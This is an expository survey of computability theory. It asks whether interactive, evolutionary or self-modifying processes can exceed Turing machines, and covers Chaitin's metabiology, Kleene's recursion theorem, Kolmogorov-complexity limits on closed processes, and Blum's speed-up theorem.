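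In their other reply, they turn an ordinary three-tape Turing machine into a persistent one by replacing every move into its halting state with a move into its start state. The machine then reads further input while its earlier results remain on the work tape. It is still a Turing machine, though one that never halts. They add that Turing's 1950 test for machine intelligence has a computer exchange typed messages with a person, and that Turing saw no need for a new kind of machine to do this.

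Goldin and colleagues objected to the suggestion that a machine might receive its whole input stream in advance, because nobody can know the inputs before the environment generates them. A person's next question, for example, may depend on the computer's last answer. The objection holds for the recording, which exists only after the interaction. But computing g requires no future inputs, because one fixed program gives the right response to every possible history.

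Wegner is still right that the output of an interactive process is not a function of a tape fixed at the start. An airline reservation system's outputs, for example, depend on requests that arrive while it runs. If the inputs form an uncomputable sequence, the outputs can be uncomputable too. Cockshott and Michaelson similarly concede that a machine with outside input can accumulate information that its original program lacked. But if the environment is itself computable, one program can simulate both the process and its environment, so the whole exchange is computable.

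Other researchers who believe in super-Turing computation agree that interaction alone is not enough. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001), in *Beyond the Turing Limit*, write that as long as the feedback is computable, interaction only extends computation from finite strings to infinite ones. In their model of the Internet, the extra power comes from people who keep changing the sites in ways that no program generates, which has the same effect as advice. The changes must go on forever, because a designer could build any finite number of them into the system from the start. Burgin (2007), in *Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation*, identifies five sources of extra power in interaction and proves that an algorithmic system with none of them computes only what Turing machines can.

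The 2012 theorem of Wegner and colleagues does not fix the original argument, because its machines receive nothing from an environment after the start. A single input passes down a line of automata, and the machines' power comes from the choice of automata, as in the theorem about evolutionary automata. Wegner and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect interaction to include further inputs during the computation.

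### Chaitin's evolving programs

In an evolutionary algorithm, feedback from the environment usually arrives as fitness values. If a program can compute these values, it can take the environment's place, and the algorithm gains no power beyond Turing computability. Eberbach's early argument that evolution solves the halting problem used a fitness function that reaches its optimum for programs that halt. Cockshott and Michaelson answer that nobody could construct a procedure to compute it. They see a similar obstacle to evolving a program that meets a given specification. Even if the specification is itself a program, no general method can prove that an evolved program is equivalent to it.

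In *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin bases a theory of evolution on uncomputable fitness. He calls the study of randomly mutating programs metabiology. In his main model, the only organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and larger numbers are fitter. A mutation is any program that takes the organism as input and outputs a new one, which replaces the old one if it is fitter. A mutation n bits long has probability 1/2ⁿ, so a short mutation is likely even if it rewrites the whole organism.

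Chaitin measures progress by BB(N), the largest number that a program of at most N bits can output. Like the busy beaver value S(n), it grows faster than any computable function. He compares three ways of choosing mutations. The figures below leave out constant factors and, for cumulative evolution, a logarithmic factor.

| Choice of mutations | Mutations tried before fitness reaches about BB(N) | For N = 1,000 |
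|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2ᴺ | 10³⁰¹ |
| Cumulative random evolution | N² | 1,000,000 |
| Ideal design | N | 1,000 |

Exhaustive search waits for a mutation that ignores the current organism and writes out the best program of N bits. Such a mutation has a probability of roughly 1/2ᴺ. The two faster methods build on earlier progress by approximating the halting probability Ω, which is the probability that a program halts if coin tosses determine its bits:

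Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The first N binary digits of Ω are enough to solve the halting problem for every program of up to N bits. One runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program p halts. Once the total reaches the number given by those N digits, any program of at most N bits that is still running will never halt, because it would push the total above Ω.

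Chaitin's organisms carry an estimate ρ of Ω. Each one runs all programs in this way until the total reaches ρ, then outputs how many have halted. It therefore halts if ρ is below Ω and runs forever if ρ is above it. The k-th of a series of special mutations raises the estimate by 1/2ᵏ. Suppose that Ω began with the binary digits 0.1011. Slightly simplified, the ideal sequence of mutations would start like this:

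| Mutation | New estimate (binary) | Does the new organism halt? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 1/2 | 0.1 | yes | keep |
| add 1/4 | 0.11 | no | reject |
| add 1/8 | 0.101 | yes | keep |
| add 1/16 | 0.1011 | yes | keep |

Each answer gives one binary digit, so yes, no, yes, yes gives 1, 0, 1, 1. In ideal design, Chaitin picks the mutations and obtains one digit per mutation. Random evolution has to wait for the same mutations to occur in the right order. The average wait for the k-th mutation grows slightly faster than k, so the total wait for the first N grows slightly faster than N². Chaitin leaves open whether random evolution could be as fast as design.

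The third column depends on the oracle. Rejecting the second organism requires knowing that it will never halt, which no program can determine in general. Chaitin states that evolution can reach BB(N) in this model only because of the oracle, and that each use of it yields a single bit. His rates count the mutations tried and treat the oracle's answers as instantaneous. He also uses the oracle to discard mutations that never finish producing an organism, but he calls it questionable for a proof to rely on this second use. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco et al., 2016) also notes that the model's evolution rule is uncomputable.

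All three methods use the same oracle, so the differences in speed must come from the mutations. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) states that if all mutations were equally likely, approximating Ω would take exponential time. Chaitin's near-quadratic rate is therefore a result about mutation and is no evidence that evolution exceeds Turing machines. An ordinary program with access to the oracle could make the same N queries without any population or selection.

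Without the oracle, one could run each new organism for a limited time and keep raising the limit, as in the elitist search for busy beavers. Fitness would still pass BB(N) eventually, with probability one, but no computable function of N would bound how long this takes. Natural selection is closer to this version, since an animal can reproduce only during its lifetime.

Chaitin's second model shows that fitness can be uncomputable even if every organism halts. Its organisms are programs in a simple language whose loops always end. Each program computes a function, and functions that grow faster in the long run are fitter. Running two programs on any finite number of inputs cannot show which function eventually overtakes the other, so Chaitin again needs an oracle.

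### Testing a supposed oracle

For a real environment to serve as the oracle, its feedback would have to be both uncomputable and usable. Genuine coin tosses are almost surely uncomputable, but they aren't usable. Ord (2002) points out in *Hypercomputation* that any quantity that is always at least as large as S(n) would be enough, since it could replace S(n) as the time limit for n-state machines. The environment therefore would not have to give the answers to the halting problem directly.

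In 1958, Davis asked how we could rule out the possibility of extraterrestrial visitors giving us a device that computes an uncomputable function. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) treats such a device as a black box and examines how anyone could test it from its inputs and outputs alone. Suppose the box outputs "halts" or "never halts" for any given program. Running the program for long enough will confirm a correct "halts" or expose a wrong "never halts", but it cannot confirm a correct "never halts".

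A mathematical proof can sometimes confirm the answer, as happened for the five-state busy beaver machines. But proof is also limited. As Chaitin notes, a theory can determine n digits of Ω only if its axioms contain about n bits of information. A box that printed Ω digit by digit would therefore soon print digits that a given fixed theory could not check.

Even a perfect record would not prove that the box was an oracle, because some ordinary program could have produced the same answers, as with the record of a changing synapse. Davis makes this point in general terms in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, and *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* reduces the difficulty to the problem of induction, the question of how finitely many observations can justify a general claim.

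*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports one reply, that we also cannot verify in finite time that an ordinary computer is right on every input. This is true, but we trust the computer for other reasons. We can often prove that its program is correct, and well-tested physics explains why its circuits follow the program. Ord thinks that we could likewise trust an oracle only if our best physical theory predicted that the process would produce the right answers. Such a theory and a long record of correct answers would together be strong evidence, though the theory would itself rest on finitely many observations.

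Some statistical tests give the right answer in the limit. *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* considers how to test whether a device generates an uncomputable number. The physicist David Deutsch had argued that this is hopeless, because every experiment yields only finitely many digits. But Thomas Cover had devised a test for a similar problem, whether the mean of a random sequence is rational. The data are always compatible with both rational and irrational means, but for every rational mean and almost every irrational one, the test will, with probability one, give only correct answers from some point on. As with other answers reached in the limit, the experimenter never learns that this point has come. Correctly concluding that a number is uncomputable also would not make its digits useful.

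Ord sees little hope of finding the answers to the halting problem in nature, but more hope of finding a quantity that grows fast enough to bound S(n). Even that would have little practical use, because S(6) is already far more steps than any computer could run.

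## Algorithms that rewrite themselves

The remaining possible source of computing power beyond a Turing machine's is self-modification. Wegner and Eberbach relied on it when they argued that evolution changes the algorithm in each generation. A Turing machine's transition function is fixed throughout a run, so a search that keeps changing its own rules seems to need a different machine for each set of rules. Cockshott and Michaelson find a similar argument in a 2002 paper by Eberbach, in which the fitness operator is part of the machine and evolves with it.

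A program is text, so a machine can rewrite it on its tape like any other data. One fixed program can therefore produce the whole series of changing rules if the series has a finite starting point and each change is computable.

### One program for the whole history

Let p[t] be the program in use in generation t, and let d[t] be its data, including the population. When p[t] runs, it may read both texts, and it outputs the next pair (p[t+1], d[t+1]). Let U be a universal machine. A fixed program R can then follow the process like this:

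1. Write (p[0], d[0]) on the tape.
2. Use U to run the program in the current pair on that pair.
3. Replace the current pair with the output and return to step 2.

R starts with the right pair. If it has the right pair in generation t, then U produces the right pair for generation t + 1, so by induction R reproduces the entire history. R itself never changes, even if p[1000] shares no instructions with p[0]. If some p[t] runs forever without producing a successor, R also runs forever at generation t.

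Some programs change their own instructions while running. The same proof covers them if each step is a single instruction instead of a generation. The state is then the whole memory, and the fixed rule is to fetch the next instruction from memory and carry it out. Ordinary computers work this way, since they store programs and data in the same memory while the circuits that execute instructions stay fixed. *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* proves a version of this result for malware, which often rewrites itself to hide its code, and shows how to convert such a program into one that never modifies itself.

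The classical theorems therefore apply to the whole process, not just to each stage. If a process could decide the halting problem by revising its methods whenever they failed, R would be an ordinary program that decides the halting problem, which is impossible. No later revision could help, because R already includes every revision.

A later program may still be able to do far more than p[0], and self-modification can add power to machines weaker than Turing machines. Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, studied Ianov schemata, a simple kind of abstract flowchart. An ordinary schema could match some forms of self-modification, but not certain programs that grow as they run. A growing program can use its own text as memory. For example, a finite automaton that added a state to itself for every a it read could count the a's and so accept the language aⁿbⁿ.

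A Turing machine gains no computing power from self-modification, because its tape already gives it unlimited memory. Morse (2018), in *Pure Infinitely Self-Modifying Code is Realizable and Turing-complete*, describes code in which every instruction only modifies other instructions, and shows that such code can carry out the operations of a Turing machine. Self-modification alone is therefore enough to compute anything a Turing machine can, but nothing more.

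### A search that mutates its own mutation rate

Evolution strategies, which adjust how widely they mutate as they run, are a practical example. A simplified one searches for the number 0. Its only individual has a position x and a step size σ, and is fitter the closer x is to 0. One coin toss decides whether the child's σ is double or half the parent's, and another decides whether this new σ is added to or subtracted from the parent's x. If the child is fitter, its x and σ replace the parent's.

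| Generation | Parent (x, σ) | Possible steps | Tosses | Child (x, σ) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 1) | ½ or 2 | double, down | (8, 2) | keep child |
| 1 | (8, 2) | 1 or 4 | double, down | (4, 4) | keep child |
| 2 | (4, 4) | 2 or 8 | double, up | (12, 8) | keep parent |
| 3 | (4, 4) | 2 or 8 | halve, down | (2, 2) | keep child |
| 4 | (2, 2) | 1 or 4 | halve, down | (1, 1) | keep child |

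The third column shows the variation operator changing from one generation to the next. The whole run still follows the single fixed rule for the pair (x, σ) given above the table, although one could also describe it as a series of different machines, each with its own operator.

The factor of 2 could also mutate if we add it to the pair as a third number. So could the rule that changes the factor, and so on. Instead of adding a number for each level, we can store the whole text of the variation and selection operators and let mutation alter any part of it. R covers all of these levels because it runs whatever program is in the current pair.

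Changing the rules can make a search much faster. Suppose the search starts a million units from its target, 0, tries all four combinations of tosses in each generation and keeps the best result. As a result, it doubles its step size every time and comes within 50,000 of the target after 19 generations. With a fixed step of 1, it would need 950,000 generations to get that close. The reduction to R concerns what a process can compute, so it is compatible with large gains in speed.

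### What the reduction requires

The proof relies on three conditions:

- The first program and its data are finite texts.
- Each update is computable. This is automatic if the current program writes the next one, because whatever U outputs is another finite text that U can run.
- R receives any outside input that the process receives, including coin tosses and measured fitness values.

If there is outside input, R computes each pair from the starting pair and the input so far. Recording the input and replaying it later, as with the teletype tape, produces the same history.

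Eberbach's original evolutionary Turing machine seems to meet these conditions, because each machine and population pair evolves from the previous one, as in the 2006 version by Burgin and Eberbach.

Cockshott and Michaelson reply with a short version of the reduction. A universal Turing machine can run a machine that modifies its own encoding, so the stopping condition may change during the run and the machine may never meet it. They find this unremarkable. They also point out that Eberbach is inconsistent in claiming that evolutionary algorithms include all algorithms and more, while saying that a Turing machine can encode every evolutionary algorithm.

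Eberbach also stated that a universal Turing machine cannot solve the halting problem for a universal evolutionary Turing machine. Cockshott and Michaelson find this plausible, but it is not evidence that the evolutionary machine is more powerful, because a universal Turing machine cannot solve its own halting problem either.

The reduction does not apply to Burgin and Eberbach's later theory, which drops the first condition. In 2013, they wrote that finite words can encode periodic evolutionary automata but not evolutionary automata in general. Finite words can also encode any other sequence that a program generates. An automaton without a finite code does not fit on a universal machine's tape at the start, so R does not cover it. The extra power comes from the infinite sequence, not from self-modification, since the automata in Eberbach's proof never rewrite anything.

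### Kleene's recursion theorem

In the reduction, R hands each program its own text. A program can also produce its own text without such help, by a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Let f be any computable procedure that always halts and turns program texts into program texts. Kleene's recursion theorem states that there is a program e for which

φ_e ≃ φ_f(e),

where φ_e is the function that e computes. In other words, e and its rewritten version f(e) give the same output on every input, or both run forever.

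The proof constructs e. For any program text u, let d(u) be the text of a program that, on input x, first runs u on u's own text and then runs the resulting program on x. Writing down d(u) does not require running u. Now let v be a program that turns any text u into f(d(u)), and let e be d(v). On input x, e runs v on v's own text, which gives f(d(v)), that is, f(e). It then runs f(e) on x, so e behaves exactly as f(e) does.

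Suppose that f turns any text into a program that prints that text. Then e prints its own text. In the programming language Python, such a program can fit on one line:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The part in quotation marks is a template for the whole program. The last instruction inserts the template into itself at %r, turns %% into a single %, and prints the result. John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing automaton, from the late 1940s, works the same way. The automaton contains a blueprint of its own machinery and uses it twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as text to copy into the offspring.

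By the same method, a program can count its own instructions, simulate its first thousand steps or output an altered copy of itself. But even with its own text, a program may still be unable to work out whether it will ever halt. Since e is an ordinary program, this kind of self-reference adds nothing to what Turing machines can compute.

The theorem also limits self-improvement. Any computable rewriting procedure f that always halts leaves the input-output behaviour of at least one program unchanged, so f cannot improve what every program computes, although it may make programs faster.

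### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use the recursion theorem to build an endless sequence of self-improving programs. They were inspired by von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. They propose that the corresponding threshold for self-improving AI is introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to change itself.

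Their program obtains its own text e and has three further parts. A simulator f_T runs e for at most T steps, an evaluator V judges the record of that run, and a modifier M rewrites the text. The program then outputs its successor,

e′ = M(V(f_T(e))).

Each successor does the same with its own text, which gives a sequence S₀, S₁, S₂, … . The simulation needs the limit T because it might otherwise never end, and the recursion theorem requires a procedure that always halts.

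The argument depends on a program that outputs its own rewritten version, as a definition in the appendix specifies. The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, just as it guarantees one that prints itself. The equation in the paper's main text does not quite describe this program. Under that equation, the program and its rewritten version compute the same function, which would mean that the rewriting had not changed the program's behaviour.

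Zhang and colleagues prove that this self-reference has to be set up only once. As long as the modifier leaves the program's core unchanged and keeps the program's self-description up to date, every successor can also produce its own text. One ordinary program can run S₀, then run its output S₁, and so on forever, so the sequence stays within Turing computability.

Their completeness theorem, which states that any such program can reach any source code through finitely many rewrites, is too strong. By their own definition, the evaluator and modifier stored in a program determine its successor, so each program has only one possible series of successors. If the modifier returns every text unchanged, the program can reach only itself. The proof substitutes a modifier that works through all possible texts, so it shows only that, for any given text, some modifier leads to it. That is almost trivial,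 since a modifier can simply output that text.

Zhang and colleagues infer from this theorem that no safety rule in a program's own text can be unconditionally secure, and that such security requires a boundary outside the program. The inference fails for the same reason. If a modifier copies both the rule and itself unchanged into every successor, the rule lasts forever unless something outside the program interferes.

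Another theorem by Zhang and colleagues covers programs that can make any chosen edit to themselves without receiving their own text from outside. Such a program must be able to produce its complete text, but a finite text cannot contain a full literal copy of itself as a part. They conclude that the program must contain a shorter description of itself and code to expand it. They also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, which is relevant to whether a system can verify its own rewrites.

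The threshold is a conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if the first self-improving unit has this introspective architecture. A looser version adds that systems below the threshold stall or get worse, while those above it improve with each round. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the architecture is necessary, not that it guarantees better performance. They judge that current language models show only fragmentary "quasi-introspection", but they present this as an assessment of the models' design, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem.

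There are good reasons to doubt the conjecture. In the reduction, p[t] can keep rewriting itself forever without containing a description of itself, because R supplies its text. Zhang and colleagues would not count this as autonomous. But a program that reads its own file from a disk also receives its text from outside, and it is hard to see why that should make its improvements stall. They also place random mutation below the threshold, although they describe random changes to the blueprint of von Neumann's automata as leading to Darwinian evolution.

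It is easy to give ordinary software access to its own text, because the recursion theorem provides a mechanical way to add this access to any program. It may be much harder for a neural network to obtain and use a description of its billions of weights. But that would be an engineering difficulty, and the recursion theorem does not establish that overcoming it is what makes improvement last.

### Minds that pass through many machines

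Kurt Gödel raised a deeper objection to treating a changing system as one machine. In a 1972 note, he read Turing's 1936 paper as arguing that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones, and called this a philosophical error because it ignores that the mind is constantly developing. Even if the mind has only finitely many possible states at each stage, he thought, their number might grow without limit. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, replies that Turing was not trying to establish that claim about mental procedures in 1936.

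A growing number of states does not escape the reduction, because the pair on R's tape can also grow without limit. To escape it, the development itself would have to be non-mechanical. Gödel's best candidate was the search for ever stronger axioms of infinity. These axioms assert that larger and larger infinite sets exist, and they can settle questions that earlier axioms leave open. According to *On mind & Turing's machines* (Sieg, 2006), Gödel thought this process might yield a function that no program computes, but he conceded that it was not yet a well-defined procedure.

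*The Mathematical Objection* (Copeland, 2008) collects Turing's remarks on an argument that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows the mind is not a machine. For any machine that proves only true statements of arithmetic, there is a true statement it cannot prove, yet a mathematician may be able to prove it by a new method. In a letter of about 1940 to the mathematician Max Newman, Turing answered that one can think of various machines that allow different sets of proofs, and choose a more suitable one. In a 1947 lecture, he proposed that a machine could learn by altering its own instructions.

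Copeland calls this the multi-machine picture of mind. Each stage of a mind's development is equivalent to some Turing machine, but different stages are equivalent to different machines. Copeland and Shagrir develop the idea in *Turing versus Gödel on computability and the mind* (2013). Arana explains in *Computability*, a review of the volume containing their paper, that they think a mind becomes a new machine when it breaks with its existing mechanical "discipline" and learns new processes.

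Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that if the general plan for the development of a race of theorem-proving machines is mechanical, "the whole race can be summarised in one machine". This is the reduction to R. Its main condition is that the plan is mechanical, which the picture above leaves undecided.

A series of theories of arithmetic illustrates such a summary. The series starts with a theory T₀ whose theorems are all true, and each later theory adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, each later theory proves something that its predecessor could not. But one program can list the theorems of every theory in the series, and the combined theory cannot prove its own consistency either. A learner could add the statement that the combined theory is consistent and start a longer series. If a program determines how the learner continues,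 though, a single program can also list the theorems of the longer series.

Copeland leaves open whether a program could generate the series of machines that an idealised mathematical community passes through. If the human mind can in principle settle every mathematical question, a view he calls rationalistic optimism, then no program could generate the series. Such a program would make it possible for a single program to list all the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Gödel accepted this optimism, but in 1951 he concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are number-theoretic problems it can never solve. Turing was more cautious, and observed in 1950 that people had merely stated, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limitations.

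Copeland suggests that Turing might have attributed any uncomputability in the series to randomness, since he wanted learning machines to include a random element. Random choices could produce an uncomputable series, but they would not support rationalistic optimism. No ordinary program lists exactly the truths of arithmetic, so by the theorem of de Leeuw and colleagues, a program that tosses fair coins has probability zero of doing so.

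History cannot settle the matter, just as the record of a changing synapse cannot, because human mathematicians have passed through only finitely many stages so far and the dispute is only about a series that continues forever. If a learner starts as a finite program and all its later stages result from running that program, the reduction already answers the question.

### Predicting a program that changes

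The reduction does little to help predict or understand a particular system, because R is the same for every self-rewriting process. Only the starting pair and any outside input differ. The best way to find out what p[1000] looks like may be to run the first thousand generations. Turing expected that the instructions of his learning machine would eventually "have altered out of all recognition".

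No general method can predict whether a process that rewrites itself will ever make a particular change. For example, a process could simulate an arbitrary program p and add a certain instruction to its own text only if p halts. A method that could predict, for every p, whether the process will ever add the instruction would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Malware analysts face a practical version of this difficulty. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* calls analysing self-modifying programs a big challenge, and proposes a model in which a machine with a stack can change its own transitions. Such a model can be much more compact than an ordinary machine with every version of the rules built in. For example, a machine that can switch each of 100 rules on or off has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of rules, and an ordinary machine might need a separate group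 of states for each set.

The single-machine description is more useful for questions about what stays the same. If one can prove that an update never alters a particular part of the program, whatever the rest of the pair contains, then by induction that part survives every generation. Without such a proof, the part's survival through a million generations does not guarantee that it will survive the next.

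## How far a computable process can keep improving

A self-rewriting process can keep producing novelty and improving even if one finite program can reproduce its whole history, so that everything it will ever produce is already implicit in a text of fixed length. However, there are exact limits on what a closed process can gain and on what any program can recognise as a gain.

### Kolmogorov complexity and closed processes

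The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s is the length of the shortest program that outputs s and halts:

K(s) = min { |p| : U(p) = s },

where U is a fixed universal machine and |p| is the length of p in bits. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on s, because each machine can interpret the other's programs. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, since a very short program prints it. Most strings have no short program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard counting argument. If every program marks its own end, there are at most 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs of up to n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million strings of n bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

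Now take a deterministic process that receives nothing from outside. Let S be its update rule, M₀ its starting state and Mₜ its state after t generations. A program that contains S, M₀ and the number t can apply the rule t times and print the result. Therefore

K(Mₜ) ≤ K(S) + K(M₀) + K(t) + c,

where the constant c covers the instructions for putting the parts together.

Suppose the rule takes 100,000 bits to describe, the starting state takes 1,000, and the process runs for a trillion generations. A trillion has 40 binary digits, and about 50 bits are enough to encode it so that a decoder can tell where it ends. The final state therefore has a complexity of at most about 101,050 bits plus c, even if it fills a memory of a billion bits. Doubling the number of generations raises the limit by only about one bit.

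The limit keeps rising, though, and so does the complexity itself if the process never repeats a state. Given Mₜ, S and M₀, a program can rerun the process until Mₜ appears and count the generations, so K(t) cannot exceed K(Mₜ) by more than a constant. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* uses this argument to show that the complexity of the state stays within a constant of the complexity of the generation number. This growth is modest, since a program that only counts 1, 2, 3, … matches it. A process with a fixed amount of memory cannot sustain even this growth, because it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself.

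Random bits and outside data can raise the limit much faster. If each generation uses 100 genuine coin tosses, the limit rises by up to 100 bits per generation instead of by a fraction of a bit. Ordinary software usually takes its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, and then only the short seed raises the limit. Outside data add at most their own complexity. An environment that only accepts or rejects each proposal adds at most one bit per generation. If a program inside the process makes those decisions, they add nothing, because that program is already part of S.

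### Listing everything and choosing something

The bound allows a closed process to produce any string. A short program can list all strings in order of length, and the list will include every book, proof and piece of software that anyone will ever write. The program can also run each string as a program, taking turns among them as in the procedure that lists the halting programs. The bound still holds because picking out a particular string requires its position in the list, which takes about as many bits to state as the string itself. For example, the program reaches a particular string of 1,000 bits only after going through all the shorter ones, of which there are about 10³⁰¹.

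The difficulty is to pick out the valuable strings. Suppose a program D can recognise the first state worth keeping. Then S, M₀ and D together determine when that state appears, and the term for time drops out:

K(Mₜ) ≤ K(S) + K(M₀) + K(D) + c.

However long the search lasts, the state that D selects cannot be much more complex than the process and the criterion together. D also cannot require high complexity directly, because no program can compute K. If one could, a slightly longer program could find and print the first string with complexity above a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the related point that a change to a self-improving AI system is an improvement only relative to some criterion, which has to remain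 meaningful as the system changes.

However, a ceiling on Kolmogorov complexity is not a ceiling on skill. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in board games by learning only from games against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, so the trained network contains little information by this measure. But Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time. The short description of the network amounts to "carry out the training", so anyone who has only that description must still do all the computation. Similarly, a mathematician who proves a theorem from known axioms adds almost nothing to the axioms' Kolmogorov complexity.

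Finzi and colleagues therefore define a different quantity, epiplexity, as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Deterministic computation can increase epiplexity, and the Kolmogorov bound does not apply to it. It seems the better measure of what a closed process gains by computing.

### Two definitions of open-ended evolution

Researchers in artificial life call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new and sometimes more complex organisms. Santiago Hernández-Orozco, Francisco Hernández-Quiroz and Hector Zenil formally defined a process as open-ended with respect to a complexity measure C if, for every time t, there is a time t′ with C(Mₜ′) > C(Mₜ). They point out that this definition is too easy to meet, because the program that lists all strings satisfies it when C is Kolmogorov complexity.

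Their stronger version changes two things. First, the complexity may fall below levels already reached, but only by amounts that grow more slowly than the complexity itself. Second, C must give low values to both random strings and very regular ones. One such measure is sophistication, which splits a short description of a string into a program that captures its structure and an input that supplies the rest, and counts only the program. A random string has low sophistication because the program only has to copy its input.

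The process must also be adapted to an environment infinitely often, though not necessarily always. A state M is adapted to an environment E if some program of at most ε bits outputs E when given M. For example, M might be an organism's genetic code and E the position of its food. The main theorem applies when the process and the environment are both computable and the process never repeats a state. If the states at the adaptation times δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, … show strong open-endedness as measured by two variants of sophistication, no program can compute δᵢ from i. A corollary is that no program can list any infinite subset of these times.

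A computable schedule forces the structure to collapse repeatedly. Suppose some program computes δᵢ from i. Whenever i is a random number, that fixed program captures all the structure in δᵢ, and i adds only noise. The state at time δᵢ is the output of the update rule applied δᵢ times, so it has little more structure than δᵢ has. Most numbers are close to random, so the structure collapses infinitely often, which strong open-endedness forbids.

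Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conclude that strong open-endedness requires undecidability, but the process itself can still be computable. Their own example is a version of Chaitin's metabiology, which follows an uncomputable rule and produces busy beaver values. A program that counts 1, 2, 3, … also passes through all of those values, and it meets the strong definition at those moments, although no program can compute when they occur.

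The theorem is more restrictive than they suggest. A program can list all the times at which a computable process is adapted to a computable environment by running every program of up to ε bits on each state and waiting for one of them to output E. By the corollary, the states at all the adapted times together cannot show strong open-endedness. Only a subset of them can, and no program can select such a subset.

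The result also depends on the measure of complexity. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that it holds for every adequate measure, but acknowledge that a known algorithm challenges this conjecture. The algorithm produces "deep" strings, which take a long time to compute from their shortest descriptions.

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, use a stricter definition that excludes closed computable processes. They call intelligence open-ended if it keeps extending the framework in which it represents the world, with extensions that add information that cannot be reduced to what came before. They prove that no architecture with a fixed description, a fixed transition mechanism and a fixed starting condition can do this. Under the closed-system bound, a million extensions that each added one irreducible bit would add a million bits to the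 history, but the step number supplies only about 30. Connecting finitely many such systems doesn't help, because together they form one larger closed system.

Each new framework must also preserve the valid inferences of the old one and settle at least one question that the old one could not. A series of arithmetical theories, each adding the statement that its predecessor is consistent, meets both conditions. But one program generates the whole series, so it is not open-ended under the information requirement. That requirement seems too strict as a general test of novelty. The definition identifies what a process can get only from outside, but random noise can supply irreducible information just as well as a useful discovery can.

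### Functions with no fastest program

A process may also improve without producing anything more complex, by doing the same task faster. Here the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that improvement need never end. For any computable function r, however fast it grows, his speed-up theorem provides a computable function f with the following property. For every program i that computes f, there is another program j that also computes f and satisfies

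r(Tⱼ(n)) ≤ Tᵢ(n) for all but finitely many inputs n,

where T(n) is the running time on input n. If r(x) = 2ˣ, the second program takes at most the logarithm of the first one's time. A third takes at most the logarithm of that, and so on without end.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, prove the theorem by measuring memory instead of time, and then carry the result over. They define a series of memory limits by h(1) = 1 and h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1. For r(x) = 2ˣ it begins 1, 3, 9, 513 and then jumps to about 2.7 × 10¹⁵⁴. The construction of f runs through all machines, numbered 1, 2, 3, …:

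1. On input n, look for the lowest-numbered machine i below n that is still on the list and uses fewer than h(n − i) squares of tape on that input.
2. If there is one, let f(n) be its output plus 1 and cross it off the list. Otherwise let f(n) be 0.

Crossing off a machine makes f differ from its output, so a machine that computes f is never crossed off. If machine i computes f, it must therefore use at least h(n − i) squares on all large inputs. But for any k, some machine computes f with at most h(n − k) squares on large inputs. This machine has a built-in table of the values of f up to the point where every machine numbered k or lower that will ever be crossed off has been. Beyond that point it can ignore those machines, which have the highest space limits. Taking k = i + 1 gives a program that uses less space than machine i by the required margin.

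The proof does not show how long the table must be. Some of the first k machines never leave the list, and no general method can determine which ones, so we cannot tell when the last departure has happened. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) notes that knowing how many of them leave would be enough. That number is between 0 and k, so the faster program is one of at most k + 1 candidates, but no program can always choose the right one. Blum proved in 1971 that, for large enough r, no program can take an arbitrary program for f and return one that is faster by the margin r. He had claimed this in 1967 on the basis of a weaker result that did not establish it, and he corrected the mistake himself.

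The weaker result bears directly on self-improvement. Suppose a computable process produces an endless series of programs that all compute f correctly. Hartmanis and Hopcroft describe a single program that generates the series and runs its members in turn, with gradually more tape, until one gives the answer. On large inputs, this program needs at most a constant factor more memory than any program in the series. So even if the versions improve forever, one fixed program nearly matches them all from the start. By the speed-up theorem, there are also much better programs that the process never reaches.

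According to van Emde Boas, Blum also showed that a program can find faster versions if those versions are allowed to give wrong answers on finitely many inputs. The new program then searches for a better method itself and may give wrong answers until it finds one.

The theorem has limited practical importance. The faster program may overtake the slower one only on inputs too large for anyone to use, and the table that makes it fast may be enormous. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) notes that the functions were constructed to prove the theorem, and that for a wide class of problems Leonid Levin's search theorem guarantees a program that is optimal up to a constant factor. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a single algorithm that solves any well-defined problem within a factor of five of the fastest program,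 plus lower-order terms. Blum's theorem does not rule this out because the algorithm considers only programs that come with a proof of correctness.

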